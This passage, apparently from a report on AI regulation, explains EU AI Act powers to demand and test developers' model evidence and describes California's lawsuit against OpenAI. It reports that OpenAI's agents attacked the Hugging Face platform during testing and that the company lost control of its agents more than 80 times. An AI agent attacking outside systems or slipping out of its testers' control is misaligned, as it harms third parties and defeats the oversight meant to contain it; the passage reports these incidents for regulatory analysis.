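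The EU's AI Act gives regulators the clearest way to get the underlying evidence. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry them out.

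Article 101 allows fines if a developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to such a request, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to deceive it. A misleading number in a public card would fall under this provision only if the company also submitted that number to the Commission. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

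### The nearest court cases

No public case under these laws appears to have depended on a reported safety score. The closest is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The disputed statements describe safeguards, and the state sued under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53.

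*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. Florida had filed its own suit in June, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The courts haven't yet decided either case.

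The California case also suggests how far a regulator's powers reach in practice. The state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but seven weeks after the September subpoena, the state was still asking for the records behind that number.
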